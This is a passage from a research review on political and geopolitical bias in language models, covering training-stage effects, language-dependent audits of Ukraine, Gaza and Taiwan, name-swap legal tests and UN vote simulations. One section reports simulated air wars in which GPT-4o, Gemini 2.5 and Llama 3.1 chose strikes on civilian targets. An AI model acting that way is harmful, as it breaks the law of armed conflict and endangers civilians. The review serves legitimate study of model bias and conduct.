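Researchers have compared base and post-trained models more often on domestic politics, and several find that post-training has the larger effect. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models have almost no overall political bias and that their post-trained versions are clearly further left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from an American election survey. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. After post-training, their answers were about as consistent as those of strong partisans.

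Base models are hard to test, which affects these studies too. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that base models often write incoherent text or ignore instructions, which can make their biases look smaller than they are. Suppose a base model gives a left-wing answer 80% of the time when it understands the question, but answers at random half of the time. A test would record only 65% left-wing answers.

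*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduces this problem by putting example questions and answers in the prompt. The base versions of Llama and OLMo didn't answer yes or no without these examples. When the examples were included, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the direction of the bias on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting. So some of the apparent neutrality of base models may come from tests that don't suit them.

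The best evidence for pretraining comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), in which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined training text as well as models. They sampled the corpora behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and classified documents by political leaning. For Olmo 3, they could also check the post-training data and the model at each stage, which Bladon and Bent recommend as the next step for geopolitical bias.

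Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and by 6.28 to 1 in the data for its first post-training stage. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in the training data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection, and found a correlation of 0.88. This correlation was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training.

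This makes it harder to argue that base models have no political views, but it doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers. The three corpora took similar positions, so the comparison is little help in predicting what would happen if a developer used very different text. Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data also leaned the same way, so finding out which stage matters more would require a model whose two sets of data lean in different directions.

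Findings about domestic politics may also not generalize well to wars. English web text contains plenty of argument on both sides of a question like immigration, but probably much less from both sides of a border clash between two countries where few people write in English.

### How both results can be true

Waight and colleagues changed the text a model was trained on before post-training and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training without changing the corpus. Each study therefore measured the effect of one stage, which doesn't rule out an effect at the other. For example, if official text added 0.3 to a model's log-odds for some country and post-training added 3, the first team would correctly find an effect of 0.3 and the second an effect of 3.

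Pretraining and post-training may also interact. The Chinese post-training examples weakened the effect of the scripted news, and other examples might strengthen it. Post-training could make some associations from pretraining more prominent without adding new facts about the countries. In that case, neither stage would account for the whole bias.

Another difference is that Waight and colleagues asked mostly about leaders, institutions and political systems, while Bladon and Bent asked who was right in an invented clash between states. A model could learn from scripted news to call China a "people's democracy" without learning to take China's side in an airspace dispute.

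The evidence suggests that both pretraining and post-training matter. Post-training can outweigh pretraining when a model makes a simple choice between two countries, as it did in Qwen. Pretraining seems more likely to affect which facts and legal phrases a model uses in a long answer, because the model sees most of them during that stage, but neither study measured this. The title *It's the humans, not the data* overstates the results, since all the base models had at least a slight tilt and the test may have missed larger ones.

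### Why American government text remains untested

Waight and colleagues used scripted news in their training experiment, rather than statutes or diplomatic letters, but they argue that other powerful institutions can influence models in the same way. They support this with a small study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries. These schedules are closer to ordinary government text, but they state facts, and a model that repeats them isn't taking a government's side in a dispute.

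They expect an institution's influence to be strongest under three conditions:

- It produces a large amount of text on its subject.
- It phrases its main ideas consistently.
- Its language is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country.

American official text meets the first condition on some subjects. The State Department's legal arguments may meet the second, since lawyers tend to reuse approved wording. English clearly does not meet the third, because it is the most common language in training data and people in many countries use it to criticise the United States.

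Llama 2's training data contained very little Chinese, so little other text offset the scripted articles. Because the data included an enormous amount of English about American foreign policy, adding 6,400 State Department statements would probably change the model's answers less than the Chinese articles did, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The 37-country audit leaves out the United States because English is spread across so many countries. It also uses English answers as its main point of comparison, so it would not reveal an American slant in those answers. Waight and colleagues repeated part of the audit with Spanish and Chinese as the comparison languages and got mostly the same results. That makes it less likely that something peculiar to English produced the pattern, but it doesn't measure how the models treat the United States.

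Bladon and Bent didn't measure or change the amount of official text in any corpus, so their results can't show whether such text contributed to the small tilt in the base models. The tilt might equally come from newspapers or social media. Separating the effects of these sources would take an experiment that removes or replaces government text and then applies the same post-training to every version of the model.

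Even if that experiment traced a slant to the corpus, a developer might be able to reduce the slant by changing only the post-training, which would be much cheaper than pretraining the model again.

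## Audits of how models describe wars and disputes

Audits test finished models, so they measure the slant users would encounter, whichever stage of training produced it. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 ratings in total.

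### One war in 112 languages

The statements form ten pairs, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian argument. In one pair, the first statement attributes the 2022 invasion mainly to Russia's security concerns, and the second to ambitions to dominate Ukraine. Chupilkin's measure, called the balance, is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It runs from −100 to +100. A model whose average agreement was 20 out of 100 with the pro-Russian statements and 70 with the pro-Ukrainian ones would have a balance of −50.

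Averaged over the three models, the balance was negative in every language, which means that the models always agreed more with the Ukrainian side.

| Language | Balance |
| --- | --- |
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these figures with public opinion and government policy.

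| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

For the UN votes, a vote in favour counted as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1. Where the models lean less towards Ukraine in a country's languages, the public tends to like Russia more, and the government tends to vote for Ukraine less often and send it less aid. Based on the squared correlations, a straight line accounts for about 32% of the variation in opinion, 15% in votes and 50% in aid.

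Differences between countries are small compared with the lean they share. The average balance across countries is −47.92, with a standard deviation of 4.72.

Some of the differences may also reflect a shortage of text in some languages rather than politics. After the Central African Republic, the countries at the Russian end include Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos. Chupilkin points out that several of them have military ties with Russia. But several also have official languages with very little text online, such as Sango, Dhivehi and Lao. A model that processes a statement poorly may give it a middling score, and middling scores for both sides move the balance towards zero. If the Central African Republic's balance of −38.25 is the average of Sango and French, French must be at about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country.

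The models' weaker skills in some languages can't explain the whole pattern. Russian and Mandarin have plenty of text, yet the models lean less towards Ukraine in them than in Swedish. The models lean most towards Ukraine in Ukrainian, followed by Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian, which are small languages. Translation could account for some of the gaps, since software both produced and checked the translations and nobody independently confirmed that they mean the same thing.

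The models' shared lean towards Ukraine matches what Washington published for most of the war, but also what most other governments said. In February 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on Ukraine that 93 states supported, yet the models Chupilkin tested in September 2026 still leaned heavily towards Ukraine. This is hard to explain if recent American statements are the main influence, although older ones may outnumber them in the training data.

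### Other measures of the same war

Agreement scores don't measure word choice or emphasis. In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) started from neutral English descriptions of events in the war and measured whether each model's output was closer in meaning to Russian-oriented or Ukrainian-oriented accounts from news outlets and Telegram channels. They also looked for particular techniques, including emotional manipulation and the choice of place names. Each model had its own lean, which persisted across prompts. Standard tests of factual accuracy didn't detect it, which makes sense because a sentence can be true whether it says "Kyiv" or "Kiev". But closeness to one side's accounts isn't always slant, since an accurate answer will resemble the Ukrainian account of an event if that account is correct.

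A model's sentence structure can show a different lean from its stated judgments. It could consistently call Russia's invasion of Ukraine unjustified and still write about the war as a series of Russian advances. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports that four models mentioned Russia before Ukraine 79% to 86% of the time. Sentences like "Despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appeared 30 times, while sentences in which Ukraine held out despite Russia appeared 6 times. Because Russia was the attacker, an accurate account would also contain some of this imbalance.

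Chupilkin's three models all come from American companies, and chatbots from elsewhere can differ sharply. Samokhodskyi, who founded the research group Policy Genome, used Russian to ask Alice, the most popular Russian assistant, who started the war. Alice blamed Ukraine, with backing from the West, and called the Bucha massacre staged. According to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*, two research groups put questions in English to 27 open models, and the most pro-Russian model spread disinformation in nearly a third of its answers. So not every model acquires a lean towards Ukraine from the web.

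### Rival accounts of past disputes

Earlier audits dealt mainly with territory. In 2024 Bryan Li and colleagues published BorderLines, a dataset for checking whether models answer questions about disputed territories consistently across languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites later work at Johns Hopkins University, in which answers about a border dispute were closer to India's position in Hindi and closer to China's in Chinese. Such tests reveal inconsistency, but a consistent model could still favour one country.

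In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, a team from Russian research institutes tested directly whether a model prefers one country's account of an event. They collected 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, and wrote a neutral description and two national accounts of each. The model had to choose one account, call both equally correct or call both wrong. These are the results for disputes between the United States and China.

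| Model | Maker's country | American account | Chinese account | Both correct | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31.0% | 21.4% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 28.6% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 4.8% |

All four models chose the American account more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat, a Russian model, also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time. This is some of the most direct evidence for a pro-American lean, and the developer's nationality doesn't explain it.

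The evidence is thin, however. The comparison covered only 14 events, with three answers per event, so each row of the table represents 42 answers. The team had no answer key, and the American account may be better supported in some disputes. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the team then reviewed and partly rewrote, so a model may sometimes have preferred an account because it was better written.

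The team tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer without stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American account rose from 81.0% to 83.3%, a difference of one answer. Llama called both accounts correct 52.4% of the time, up from 42.9%. Telling the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot" had a far larger effect, and every model then chose the Chinese account at least 92.9% of the time. The prompt already contained both accounts, so this result shows that models follow a clear instruction better than a vague one. It provides little evidence about how well their training covered China's view.

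Swapping the labels, so that the American account appeared as China's and vice versa, made three of the models far more likely to reject both accounts. GPT-4o-mini rejected both 42.9% of the time, up from zero. Neither the content nor the country's name explains this alone, since judging only by content would have left the models' choices unchanged and judging only by name would have reversed them. The models may have been responding to the mismatch between the labels and the content.

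### Taiwan and US–China tensions

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. An answer passed if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and avoided a list of phrases that Ko associates with Beijing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini passed every question in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed them all.

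Ko concludes that 15 of the 17 models were biased by language, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12. Seven did worse in Chinese and five in English. The only statistically significant gap was DeepSeek Chat's, with five passes in Chinese and one in English (p = 0.046). An exact version of the test, which suits small numbers better, gives p = 0.125.

A later experiment, in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), gives much clearer results because it changes only the script, converting Traditional characters into the Simplified ones that mainland China uses. When asked whether "Taiwan is part of the PRC" was true, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English.

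Bolt scored +0.58 in Traditional Chinese, +0.57 in English and +0.05 in Simplified Chinese over 16 pairs of statements, on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's). It scored almost the same in both Chinese scripts on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so it handles Simplified Chinese well enough and the gap is specific to Taiwan.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) studied writing assistance, a more ordinary use of chatbots. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They then gave each model 36,000 prompts asking for letters, reports, stories and other texts about these issues, in English and Chinese. Another model, which they had checked against human ratings, judged whether each text was favourable, neutral or critical. The table gives the percentage of favourable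 texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

In English, even the Chinese models wrote more critically on the China issues than on the US issues. This is roughly what we would expect if English training text carried an American outlook, whether from the government or the press. But the two sets of issues don't match. The China issues include the treatment of Uyghurs and cyber-espionage, on which a critical text may be accurate. The US issues include panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, on which a favourable text isn't favourable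 to the US government.

The comparison between languages is safer because the issues stay the same. All four models were much more favourable on the China issues when prompted in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the developer's country. For DeepSeek and Qwen, US policy on Taiwan was among the US issues where language mattered most.

### Death tolls and stories from Gaza

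Casualty figures are easier to check than opinions because an auditor can compare them with a record. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, picked 50 Israeli air strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish air strikes on Kurds from a conflict database. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. A small check with GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

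The Arabic answers also mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

Steinert and Kazenwadel checked whether Arabic newspapers exaggerate the death tolls and found that their reports agreed with the database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages, so the lower Hebrew figures were on average closer to the reported ones. The model had apparently confused these strikes with deadlier and more famous attacks, which Arabic text covers more heavily. A gap that looks like propaganda can therefore come from poor recall combined with uneven coverage. The Turkish news archive pointed to a different problem, because it had death tolls for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

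More recent evidence on Gaza is patchier. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which tests whether models give the same facts to users from different demographic groups, found that models' scores varied more on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than on any other topic. They ranged from 0.49 to 0.92, but the lowest came from a model that returned several empty or invalid answers. According to *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), war was far less visible in GPT-4o-mini's "Israeli" stories than in its "Palestinian" ones. In the Israeli stories it was usually distant, historical or a metaphor.

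### What would count as a neutral answer

A lean towards Ukraine could come from slanted text, wide international agreement or the facts, so a balance of zero is not automatically neutral. Neutrality can be judged by at least three standards, and they lead to different conclusions about one of Chupilkin's pro-Russian statements, which says that Russia's historical ties to Crimea are a legitimate basis for its claim to the peninsula. The matching pro-Ukrainian statement bases Ukraine's claim on its internationally recognised borders.

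A model that treated the parties equally would agree equally with both statements. The usual objection is false balance. If one claim is much weaker, equal scores make the case look closer than it is. The result also depends on who writes the statements, because a more extreme pro-Russian claim would make the same model look more pro-Ukrainian.

A better form of equal treatment applies the same rule to every country. Auditors can test for this by swapping the countries' names, as *Poli-Bias* does with legal scenarios. A model would then reject Russia's argument only if it also rejected historical ties as a basis for other countries' claims. This avoids false balance, but a model can still apply one country's preferred rule to everyone. A model that always accepted the "unwilling or unable" standard would pass the test while repeating the US government's view of the law.

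If the standard is agreement with most states, the answer on Crimea is clear. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity and not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Governments vote out of alliance, dependence and fear as well as conviction, and a majority can be wrong. But this standard would be useful for testing the claim about American text, because the majority often opposes the United States. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 153 to 10 for a ceasefire in Gaza, with the United States among the ten. None of these audits checks whether a model sides with the majority on Crimea but with the United States on Gaza, which would come closer to showing an American slant.

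An accurate answer has to break the statement into parts. Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954, and Russia recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty. A good answer would give both facts and explain that, under international law, having once held territory doesn't entitle a state to annex it. That last point is a legal judgement, although a widely shared one. On other disputes, somebody has to choose whose judgement counts as correct.

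That choice matters a lot for Taiwan. For factual questions about its status, Ko proposes Taiwan's own constitution as the reference and admits that it isn't neutral. Beijing would reject it. The benchmarks that supplied Ko's questions also count "I cannot take sides" as soft censorship and flag answers that say only that the issue is contested. This guards against false balance but can penalise a model for staying out of an argument between Taiwan's own parties. When Ko applied the keyword rules to the models' answers, 16 failed only for denying that Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, because the rules search for the forbidden phrase and ignore the word "not".

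### Tracing a lean to its source

Differences between languages are easier to interpret than the overall lean, because the facts of a war don't change with the language of the question. If a model gives two different death tolls for one air strike, at least one is wrong. So these differences are reasonable evidence that something specific to each language, most likely its training text, influences the answers. The 37-country audit by Waight and colleagues relies on the same logic. Neither it nor these comparisons can reveal a slant that is the same in every language.

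Unlike the other auditors, Ko also looked at web text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese documents from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan contained a term typical of Beijing's framing, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. This fits Bolt's answers well, but it is only a correlation, the corpus isn't Bolt's own training data, and Ko didn't separate government pages from news sites or blogs. Ko also suggests that Taiwan's strict copyright law, which carries criminal penalties, keeps Taiwanese text out of training data. That would make reuse law part of the cause, but mainland China has about sixty times as many people, so its text would dominate even without the law.

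Chatbots that search the web cite their sources. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to see which sources they cited. Such citations don't show which documents shaped the model in training.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data. Repeating an audit after changing that data could test this, but only if the audit's wording stayed the same. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, Bolt's score in Simplified Chinese rose from +0.05 to +0.24 without any change to the model.

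## Audits of how models apply international law

A government's statements are part of the evidence for what international law is. A general practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. A foreign ministry's letter to the Security Council can be evidence of both the practice and the belief, whereas a newspaper editorial is normally evidence of neither. If most of the diplomatic letters in a model's training data come from one group of states, the model may present that group's position as settled law, even though other states have objected in documents that the data barely includes. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis warn that governments may start publishing text to steer models' legal answers.

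### Questions about customary law

Deeks and Hollis questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law and checked the answers against their own expertise. The chatbots did well on familiar rules. Both answered that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty. ChatGPT also found a 2017 Nigerian statute against torture that Meta AI missed.

ChatGPT did worse when it had to document the views of states that publish less online. It said that ten countries of the Global South, including Kenya, Indonesia and Mexico, accept that a state is responsible for armed groups it controls. When asked for sources, it offered one report for all ten, from a human rights centre at the University of Pretoria, on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa. The report contained no evidence of these states' legal views. ChatGPT then pointed to an African Union meeting, but the meeting's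 published record doesn't mention the subject.

ChatGPT seems to have learned the rule from other texts and presented the ten countries as agreeing with it, which may well be true. But this kind of error counts a state as consenting when the training data doesn't include its position, which favors the states that wrote the most about the rule.

The chatbots' answers didn't always lean towards the US position. On reservations, the conditions that a state attaches when it joins a treaty, ChatGPT's answers seemed closer to the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, which the United States disputes, that a state can remain fully bound even if its reservation is invalid. Deeks and Hollis found Meta AI's answers more US-centric than ChatGPT's, but they reported on conversations and didn't score the answers. The version of ChatGPT they used had training data only up to July 2024, and newer models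 may cite sources more reliably.

### The same act with the names swapped

*Poli-Bias* tests legal reasoning on a much larger scale. Its 61 scenario templates describe war crimes (28), crimes against humanity (19), genocide (6), aggression (5) and violations of maritime law (3). In one template, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. One version has Russia bombing Ukrainians, and the other swaps the two countries. Both take place in 2028 in an invented town, so the model can't have read about the attack.

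The model must classify the act legally, defend the aggressor, defend the target, or rate the severity from 1 to 10. Of the 32 country pairs, eight have had recent armed clashes and eight have political tension. The other sixteen are controls, eight of them real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight invented, such as Estrygon and Barataria. The team tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 800 prompt pairs each, or 5,600 in total.

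Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as judge. It compared the two answers in each pair and scored the difference between them from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- framing: loaded or neutral language
- severity: how serious the act sounds, including hedges such as "may constitute"
- argumentation: how many arguments each side gets, and how developed they are
- normative reasoning: which legal standards the model cites and how it applies them
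- attribution: whom the model holds responsible

The total runs from 0 to 15, and a higher score means less even treatment. For example, when classifying the forced recruitment of 3,500 child soldiers, Mistral Small 3.2 discussed genocide if Azerbaijan was the aggressor but not if Armenia was. The pair scored 5.5.

| Model | Conflict and tension pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Premise rejected for one country only |
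| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B (US) | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (US) | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (US) | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (France) | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (China) | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B (China) | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B (China) | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

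Every model was less even-handed with countries in conflict or tension than with the controls. This gap is better evidence than the scores themselves, because any two long answers will differ somewhat. The conflict and tension scenarios scored 3.78 when the team swapped the countries, and still scored 2.54 when it reworded only the opening line of the prompt. About two thirds of a typical score is therefore ordinary variation between answers.

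The scores for individual dimensions have the same problem. Argumentation scores were the highest, but they were also high for France and Germany. Framing scores increased the most from the controls to the other pairs, by an average of 0.31 points, followed by attribution and severity scores.

### Refusals and the AI judge

Alibaba's two Qwen models have the largest gaps, partly because they often disputed the facts for one country only. The table's last column covers cases where a model called the events false or impossible, or disputed a country's status, in only one version of the scenario. When asked about Yemen bombing Saudi civilians, the larger Qwen model wrote that Yemen's forces can't drop 2,000-pound bombs. It made no such comment when Saudi Arabia was the attacker, and it reached the same legal conclusion both times.

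That objection may be accurate, so it isn't necessarily a sign of political preference. If we drop every pair in which the smaller Qwen rejected a premise, its score for conflict and tension falls from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were true also lowered the scores of both Qwen models. GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, scored low partly because it refused about a fifth of these prompts outright, usually for both countries, and two refusals count as equal treatment.

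The team checked Claude's scores against those of a second AI judge, GLM-4.7, and two people. GLM-4.7 gave higher scores but ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.93), and its scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons. The two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' assessments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with each other at 0.75 and with Claude at 0.50. Half of those pairs were ones on which the AI judges had disagreed most. On the other half, chosen at random, the people agreed with each other at 0.81 and with Claude at 0.69. Claude's scores seem reliable enough for comparing models, though I wouldn't put much weight on the score of any single pair.

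### Which countries the models favoured

Uneven treatment alone doesn't show a slant towards the United States, so the judge also named the country that came out better. About 69% of the conflict and tension pairs had a clear direction. The team then replaced the country names in a smaller set of prompts and answers with "Country X" and "Country Y" and had Claude judge them again. Of the pairs with a clear direction, the table gives the share that favoured the first country.

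| Countries | Full set | Smaller set, names visible to judge | Smaller set, names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel over Iran | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| South Korea over North Korea | 89% | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine over Russia | 86% | 82% | 72% |
| United States over China | 76% | 79% | 54% |
| United States over Canada (control) | 72% | 76% | 38% |
| Kosovo over Serbia | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| Saudi Arabia over Iran | 67% | 59% | 41% |

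With the names visible, the results appear to follow American alliances. In all of these pairs except the control, the favoured country is the United States or one of its partners, and the other is a rival of the United States or has poor relations with it. Three of the seven models are Chinese, so the makers' nationality probably does not explain the pattern.

The American lead over China nearly disappears when the names are hidden from the judge, falling to about 15 of 28 pairs. Some of the apparent slant may therefore have come from Claude, the judge, rather than the models being judged. But hiding the names also removes information that a fair judge might use, and *Poli-Bias* can't separate the two effects. The leans towards Ukraine and Kosovo weakened less when the names were hidden.

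Even if the lean were robust, its source would still be unknown, and some country pairs don't fit the pattern. China came out ahead of Taiwan by 106 pairs to 96, but a second way of asking the judge reversed that result. Of two invented countries, Aurelia beat Ferrum in 76% of the pairs that favored either one, perhaps because Aurelia's name sounds nicer.

The scenarios also avoid disputed rules, where official legal positions matter most. Nearly all describe obvious crimes, and the median severity rating was 10 out of 10.

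### Simulated military decisions

A model may explain the law correctly and still not follow it when choosing actions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model played all six unnamed countries and chose up to three actions per country each turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with only the region changed.

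The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian targets, a rule known as the principle of distinction. All three models broke it.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians, so a strike on one may or may not be lawful. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the wars went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

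Region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian targets (p = 0.763), but it did affect some models' strikes on dual-use targets. Gemini made 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and Llama made 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. One possible reason is that the training data describes many real attacks on infrastructure in the Middle East and Eastern Europe and few in the South China Sea, but the experiment didn't test this.

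These results provide little evidence about national slant because Drinkall deliberately left out country names. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and ten simulations per region could easily be too few to detect a modest difference. The experiment still shows that legal audits should cover models' decisions as well as their explanations.

### Votes at the United Nations

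UN votes allow a more direct comparison with the American position because governments have to choose how to vote. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* uses 722 Security Council records to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 on the Council's five permanent members. Overall, the models gave a more supportive picture of the United States, Britain and France, and a more negative picture of China and Russia, than the paper's baselines did.

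The most convincing of its five tests asked the models to vote as each country on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. Predicting a vote in favour when the country had voted against scored +1, the reverse scored −1, and errors involving abstentions scored half a point. Totals for the United States ranged from +16 to +24.5, so every model overestimated its support for the resolutions. For Russia, three models scored within five points of zero, while GPT-4o-mini scored −30.

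Two of the other tests compare the models' answers about the five countries with a questionable baseline, a ranking calculated from votes on the failed drafts. A vote against subtracts twice as many points as a vote in favour adds. The ranking places China first for human rights and the United States last. The tests count a model whose answers differ from this ranking as biased against China, though voting on failed drafts is a poor measure of a country's human rights record.

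In another test, the models were told that a resolution had been vetoed, when in fact it had passed, and were asked who had most likely cast the veto. Three models named Russia most often. GPT-4o-mini named the United States about 60% of the time, which doesn't fit a simple pro-American pattern. In the last test, on headlines, the average differences were very small.

Language models vote very differently from the United States when they are told not to represent any country. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models this instruction and had them vote on the text of 5,555 General Assembly resolutions adopted between 1946 and 2025. On 2,104 of these, the United States had voted against while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had voted in favour. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

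| Model | Support, all resolutions | Support where the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Support, remaining resolutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | about 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | about 86% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | about 39% |

Chupilkin also placed the models and countries on a single scale, using a method that gives more weight to resolutions that divide states clearly. For 2001 to 2025, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member. GPT-5 was 0.25 units from Russia and 2.41 from the United States. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was closest to France.

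This is the strongest evidence in these audits against a general pro-American slant, but a model that approved every resolution would also look very distant from the United States, and GPT-5 came close to doing that. The resolutions had all passed, and many open with aims that few people would reject, such as ending hunger. The last column qualifies the result, since all four models were less likely to support a resolution when the United States had opposed it, Claude by about 20 percentage points. This may not be due to American influence, because those resolutions could be more contentious.

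Being close to Russia on the scale also doesn't mean sharing its views on Ukraine, because the scale summarises every subject in one dimension. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote as delegates on 5,602 roll calls from 1946 to 2012. DeepSeek again stood out, agreeing with real delegates less often than Gemini, Qwen or GPT did.

The two main voting studies are compatible, because a model may endorse the principles in a resolution and also treat the United States as upholding them. It would then vote against the US position while wrongly predicting that the United States would agree with it. Official US text could encourage that mistake, since governments describe their policies in terms of widely shared principles, but much journalism could encourage it too.

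### A proposed test of diverging legal positions

None of these audits separates the influence of American text from that of allied text. A test could do so by asking models questions on which the United States and its allies disagree. The table below proposes four such questions but does not include any models' answers.

| Question | United States | Allies | Other positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
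| May a state strike an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it? | Yes: letter to the Security Council, September 2014 | Split: Canada used the same standard in 2015; a French defence ministry paper of 2019 generally requires a link to a state | Mexico and Brazil have objected to the standard |
| Is the Golan Heights part of Israel? | Yes: presidential proclamation, March 2019 | Britain, France and Germany said in 2019 that they did not recognise this; Israel says yes | Security Council Resolution 497 (1981) calls Israel's annexation void |
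| Does Morocco have sovereignty over Western Sahara? | Yes: presidential proclamation, December 2020 | Split: France moved close to the US view in 2024; Britain backed Morocco's autonomy plan in 2025 without recognising sovereignty | Algeria supports self-determination for the territory |
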